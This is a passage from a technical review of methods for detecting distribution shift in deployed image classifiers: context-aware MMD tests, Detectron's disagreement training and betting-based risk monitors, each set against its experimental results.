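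a(c) = (L + λnI)⁻¹ l(c),

where l(c) lists the similarities between c and the n reference contexts, L is the matrix of similarities among those contexts, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that stabilizes the calculation. The same formula gives the weights b(c) for the batch. With reference encodings sᵢ and batch encodings tᵢ,

U(c) = Σ aᵢaⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + Σ bᵢbⱼ k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − 2 Σ aᵢbⱼ k(sᵢ, tⱼ).

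If all the weights in each set were equal, this would be the ordinary MMD. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of images that have contexts similar to many others, so 700 daytime images in the batch have no more total weight than 500 in the reference set.

The method sets aside a quarter of the batch, keeps only the contexts from that quarter, and computes U(c) at them. It uses no contexts from the reference set for this. When Cobb and Van Looveren averaged over contexts from both the batch and the reference set instead, the test became badly miscalibrated.

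### Shuffling within contexts

Ordinary shuffling would give the wrong threshold here. Suppose the reference set contains 500 daytime and 500 night images, and the midsummer batch contains 700 daytime and 300 night images. After shuffling, both groups would be about 60% daytime, which would remove the permitted difference in context.

The test instead uses the propensity score e(c), the probability that a sample with context c comes from the batch. In this example, e is 700/1,200, or about 0.58, for daytime images and 300/800, or about 0.38, for night images. The p-value comes from four steps:

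1. Train a classifier on the contexts alone to estimate e(c).
2. Assign every image afresh, placing it in the batch with probability e(c) and in the reference set otherwise.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the assignment many times (100 in the experiments).
4. Take as the p-value the share of these statistics that exceed the original.

Each new batch has about 700 daytime and 300 night images, like the real batch, so the statistics show how much U varies by chance with that context mix.

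### False alarms and detections in the experiments

Cobb and Van Looveren compared their test with a simpler correction that selects reference images to match the batch's mix of contexts, then runs an ordinary MMD test. Roschewitz and colleagues' resampling by class follows the same principle.

The experiments use the KS distance to measure how far the p-values from 100 harmless batches depart from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, rather than reporting false alarm rates at a fixed level. For a perfectly calibrated test, this distance falls between about 0.05 and 0.15 in 95% of such experiments.

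| Harmless change in the batch | Context | Context-aware test | Matched context mix | Ordinary MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, spread of contexts halved | a known number | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Artificial data, new proportions of two subgroups | estimated subgroup | 0.15 | 0.32 | not given |
| ImageNet, only one of six predicted classes | network's predictions | 0.08 | 0.89 | not given |

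These distances limit the false alarm rate. A distance of 0.96 caused by p-values that are too small means that, at some significance level of 4% or lower, the test flagged at least 96% of the harmless batches. A distance of 0.08 means that the context-aware test, run at a 5% level, flagged at most 13% of them. Its true rate may well be 5%, because chance alone could produce a distance of 0.08 with 100 batches.

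The ImageNet result is the most relevant to sample bias, since a batch with only one predicted class is much like the batch of trucks. Each of the six classes combined many ImageNet classes. The simpler correction failed because it had to estimate the density of six-dimensional predictions. Its distance was 0.23 even when the batch contained all six classes in their normal proportions.

To measure detection, Cobb and Van Looveren replaced the ImageNet classes in some groups with other classes from the same group. The table gives the AUROC for the context-aware test and then for the ordinary MMD.

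| Sample size | One group changed | Three groups changed | All six changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.84, 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.65, 0.59 | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.82, 0.58 | 0.99, 0.92 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.95, 0.65 | 1.00, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Ignoring changes of context did not make the test weaker overall. When only one group changed, the test did much better than the ordinary MMD at 512 images and above, because it compares images mainly with others that received similar predictions. With 128 images, both tests were close to chance.

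This comparison kept the mix of predictions normal because a change in the mix alone would have set off the ordinary MMD. The artificial data are better evidence of how the tests handle batches that are both biased and shifted. In one experiment, the contexts in the batch fell into two clusters, and the data changed slightly in one of them. With 1,024 samples, the context-aware test reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the simpler correction.

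### When the contexts barely overlap

The test requires e(c) to be below 1 for every context in the batch, which means the reference set must be able to contain that context too. The batch doesn't have to include every context in the reference set, so a reference set that covers the whole year can be used for a batch from one afternoon.

A small overlap makes the test less sensitive. Suppose 300 of 1,000 batch images show snow, but only three of 1,000 reference images do. Then e is 300/303, or 0.99, for snow, and each new assignment leaves only about three snowy images in the reference set. The test could miss a large change in the snowy images because its result for them depends on about three examples.

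With no overlap, the result is meaningless. If e is 1 for every image in the batch and 0 for every reference image, each new assignment reproduces the original split and therefore the same statistic. None of the statistics exceeds the original, so the p-value is 0 and the test raises an alarm. If ties were counted as exceeding the original, the p-value would always be 1 and the test would never raise an alarm.

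Some natural choices of context, such as calendar date, don't work because no future batch shares a date with the reference set. An engineer has to use the hour or the season instead. Adding contexts also leaves fewer reference images for each combination. With ten classes and 24 hours, a reference set of 10,000 images has an average of about 42 for each of the 240 combinations.

Overlap is hard to test formally. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) offers an approximate check that compares the propensity scores in two datasets with a KS test. For batch monitoring, the p-value would be misleading, because the midsummer batch would fail the check even though there are plenty of reference images for both day and night. Looking for scores close to 1 is more informative. An engineer can then treat those images as a new context and report them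 separately.

### An explicit context or an implicit one

Unlike matching, the context-aware test corrects only for the variables the engineer specifies. If a clinic's patients differ from the reference population in some unrecorded way, the test will eventually flag them.

Conditioning on context uses information that matching lacks. For example, matching can accept underexposed noon images because they resemble night images. A test that conditions on the hour compares them with other noon images and can detect the fault.

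Predictions are a weaker context than the hour, because a shift can change them too. If a network both labels and encodes foxes as dogs, neither this test nor matching would detect them. Cobb and Van Looveren used encodings from a network trained without labels, which makes it less likely that both errors occur together.

The context-aware test's p-values are also better justified than those from matching. But its guarantee assumes that images are independent once their contexts are known, and consecutive video frames remain dependent even when the hour is known. The experiments used independently drawn samples, so they do not show how many false alarms the test would raise on a video stream.

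Matching is also simpler to run. The context-aware test has to invert a matrix with one row per reference image, and repeat this for every new assignment because the reference set changes. With 10,000 images, that matrix has 100 million entries. However, Cobb and Van Looveren have added their method to the Alibi Detect library, so an engineer does not have to program it.

### Training networks to disagree

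Even a perfect correction for context does not show whether a remaining difference harms the network's performance. Detectron, the detector in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, addresses this question by training new versions of the network to disagree with the original on the batch while still giving the right answers on the training data.

Changing the answers is difficult if the batch is familiar, because a version that gives new answers for ordinary trucks will also get trucks in the training data wrong. If the batch is unfamiliar, the training data hardly constrain the answers, so the version can change them with little loss of accuracy on the training data.

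For training data with labels y and a batch of m images, each version g minimizes a loss proportional to

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)),

where the first sum covers the training data, the second covers the batch and f is the original network. The function ℓ is the usual classification loss. With N classes,

ℓ̃ = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ log gᵢ(x), summed over every class i except f(x).

This loss is lowest when g assigns zero probability to the original answer and equal probability to each of the other classes. Setting λ = 1/(m + 1) makes disagreement on the whole batch count less than one correct answer on the training data.

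Detectron trains up to five versions one after another, each on the batch images whose labels the earlier versions failed to change. Training stops early if accuracy on validation data drops by more than 5%, because a large network can eventually memorize exceptions for any image. Detectron then calculates the share of the batch on which at least one version disagrees, and raises an alarm if this share exceeds the 95th percentile from 100 runs on random in-distribution samples of the same size. A second variant uses a KS test to compare the entropy of the versions' predictions, which measures how evenly they spread probability over the classes.

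The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, first for the entropy variant and then for KS tests on the softmax outputs. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for CIFAR-10, and the heart disease data are tables of patient records.

| Data | Fall in performance | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | accuracy 87% to 77% | 0.35, 0.07 | 0.56, 0.05 | 0.92, 0.12 |
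| Camelyon17, new hospital | accuracy 93% to 81% | 0.97, 0.16 | 1.00, 0.38 | 1.00, 0.87 |
| Heart disease, new countries | AUROC 0.88 to 0.70 | 0.45, 0.13 | 0.88, 0.22 | 1.00, 0.46 |

These detection rates are very high for such small batches. But all three shifts lowered performance, so the results do not show whether Detectron would also flag harmless ones. Another experiment in the study involved a harmless shift. A network trained on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees was almost equally accurate at every angle tested from −5 to 85 degrees. The study does not report whether Detectron flags the angles missing from training.

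It is also untested on biased batches, because the calibration samples were random. A batch of varied trucks should cause few alarms if the network has seen thousands of trucks and classifies them easily. A class that the network often confuses with others would probably cause more, since disagreement is easier where the original answers were doubtful. Those alarms could be useful. In Koch and colleagues' tumour data, for example, the method might flag the hospital where the network performs poorly and accept the ones where it performs well.

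Nearly identical frames are a greater concern. A network may need to learn 50 separate exceptions to change the labels of 50 varied images, but one exception could cover 50 frames of the same street. Learning that exception would hardly lower validation accuracy, so the early stop would not prevent it. Calibrating on consecutive windows would account for this, but it would require another 100 runs with up to five versions each.

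Detectron needs labelled training data and has to retrain for every batch, but it doesn't need labels for the batch itself. The retraining can be short. In one experiment with 100 images, ten training steps were enough to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1 almost perfectly. Even so, the method suits a periodic audit better than a camera that has to react within a second.

It can also miss harm, because disagreement is only a sign of possible errors. If the network type is too simple for the task, all versions that fit the training data may make the same mistake on the batch. The study illustrates this by fitting straight decision boundaries to data whose true boundary is curved. However, retraining can pick up features that the original encoding ignored. A version that learns to tell foxes from dogs could relabel the foxes and expose a shift that matching would miss.

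### Betting on the network's errors

With labels from deployment, an engineer can monitor the errors directly. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat this as a series of bets that the network's error rate is above a tolerated level ε. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. After each prediction, it receives a loss z between 0 and 1 and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where λ ≥ 0 is the size of the bet. After t predictions,

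Mₜ = Π (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)), multiplied over i = 1, …, t.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the wealth ever gets that high is at most δ, however often the monitor checks.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.1 and every bet is 2. An error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. The wealth reaches 10 after about ten predictions at an error rate of 40%, and after about a hundred at 20%.

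Timans and colleagues choose each bet from the losses so far, and bet nothing while the average loss is below ε. A long record of low losses therefore delays the alarm. Suppose ε is 10%, and the error rate rises to 40% after 1,000 predictions at 5%. The overall average does not pass 10% until about 167 predictions later. If the monitor averages only the last 50 predictions, the average passes 10% after about eight, but this shorter window also reacts more to chance runs of errors.

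In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network received a growing share of house-number photographs and had to flag them as outliers. Timans and colleagues monitored the error rate for about a hundred different flagging thresholds, with a window of 50 and one image per step. The betting monitor took an average of 349 steps to detect that a threshold had become unreliable. Tracking the average loss took 77 steps, but exceeded the permitted false alarm rate of 10% for 71% of the thresholds, while the betting monitor stayed within the limit for all of them.

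Another experiment used satellite images of buildings and land. The network was trained on images from 2002 to 2012 and monitored on images from 2013 to 2017. It gave a set of possible labels for each image, and the loss was 1 if the true label was not in the set. With one image per simulated day and a one-year window, the average delay was 239 days. Ten images per day reduced the delay to 81 days but required about 810 labels instead of 239.

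Sampling bias alone does not trigger this monitor. If the network errs on 5% of trucks and the limit is 10%, the guarantee holds for a stream of trucks just as it does for a random stream. If the network errs on 24% of one hospital's images, as in Koch and colleagues' data, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm there, and the alarm will be correct for those patients. This avoids much of the dispute over whether a familiar subgroup should count as a shift.

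The guarantee does not require independent samples, but it does require the expected loss to stay within the limit given everything that has happened so far. Consecutive frames can break this condition, because a network that misreads one frame of a parked van will probably misread the next. In the example with bets of 2, three errors in a row at the start are enough for an alarm, even if the network is correct on 95% of all frames. Using one labelled frame from each scene would largely prevent this.

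The main obstacle is that Timans and colleagues assume the true label arrives after every prediction, which is realistic for a forecast but not for a street camera. An operator could label one randomly chosen image in a hundred and keep the guarantee, but an alarm that requires ten labels would then come after about a thousand images. Timans and colleagues point to possible versions without labels. Estimated losses, such as those that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues predict from detector scores, could replace the true ones, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimates being right.

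### Choosing a correction

For a video stream without labels, matching is the most practical first check, if the engineer calibrates it on biased batches. The context-aware test is better where the causes of bias are known and recorded, as in many hospitals. Detectron or a small labelled sample can then help decide whether an alarm warrants action. A betting monitor keeps its guarantee even if it starts only after such an alarm, so an operator can reserve most of the labelling for suspicious periods. But the monitor won't start if the first check misses the shift, so some random labelling at other times is still worthwhile.

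The table also includes the class-wise thresholds of Guarrera and colleagues, which suit detectors that score one image at a time.

| Method | What may vary freely | What it needs | Shifts it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour matching | the mix of familiar encodings | stored training encodings and a threshold set on biased batches | new images with familiar encodings; shifts that affect a small part of the batch |
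| Class-wise thresholds | the mix of predicted classes | enough held-out images in each class | unfamiliar images that fall into a class with a lenient threshold |
| Context-aware test | the named context | a context for every image and reference images in the same contexts | changes within rare contexts; new classes that resemble a familiar class in both predictions and encodings |
| Detectron | inputs on which equally good networks are forced to agree | labelled training data and retraining for each batch | shifts on which all such networks make the same mistake |
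| Sequential risk monitoring | anything that keeps the expected loss within the limit | true labels from deployment | shifts that do not raise the loss above the limit; harmful shifts that end before enough labels arrive |
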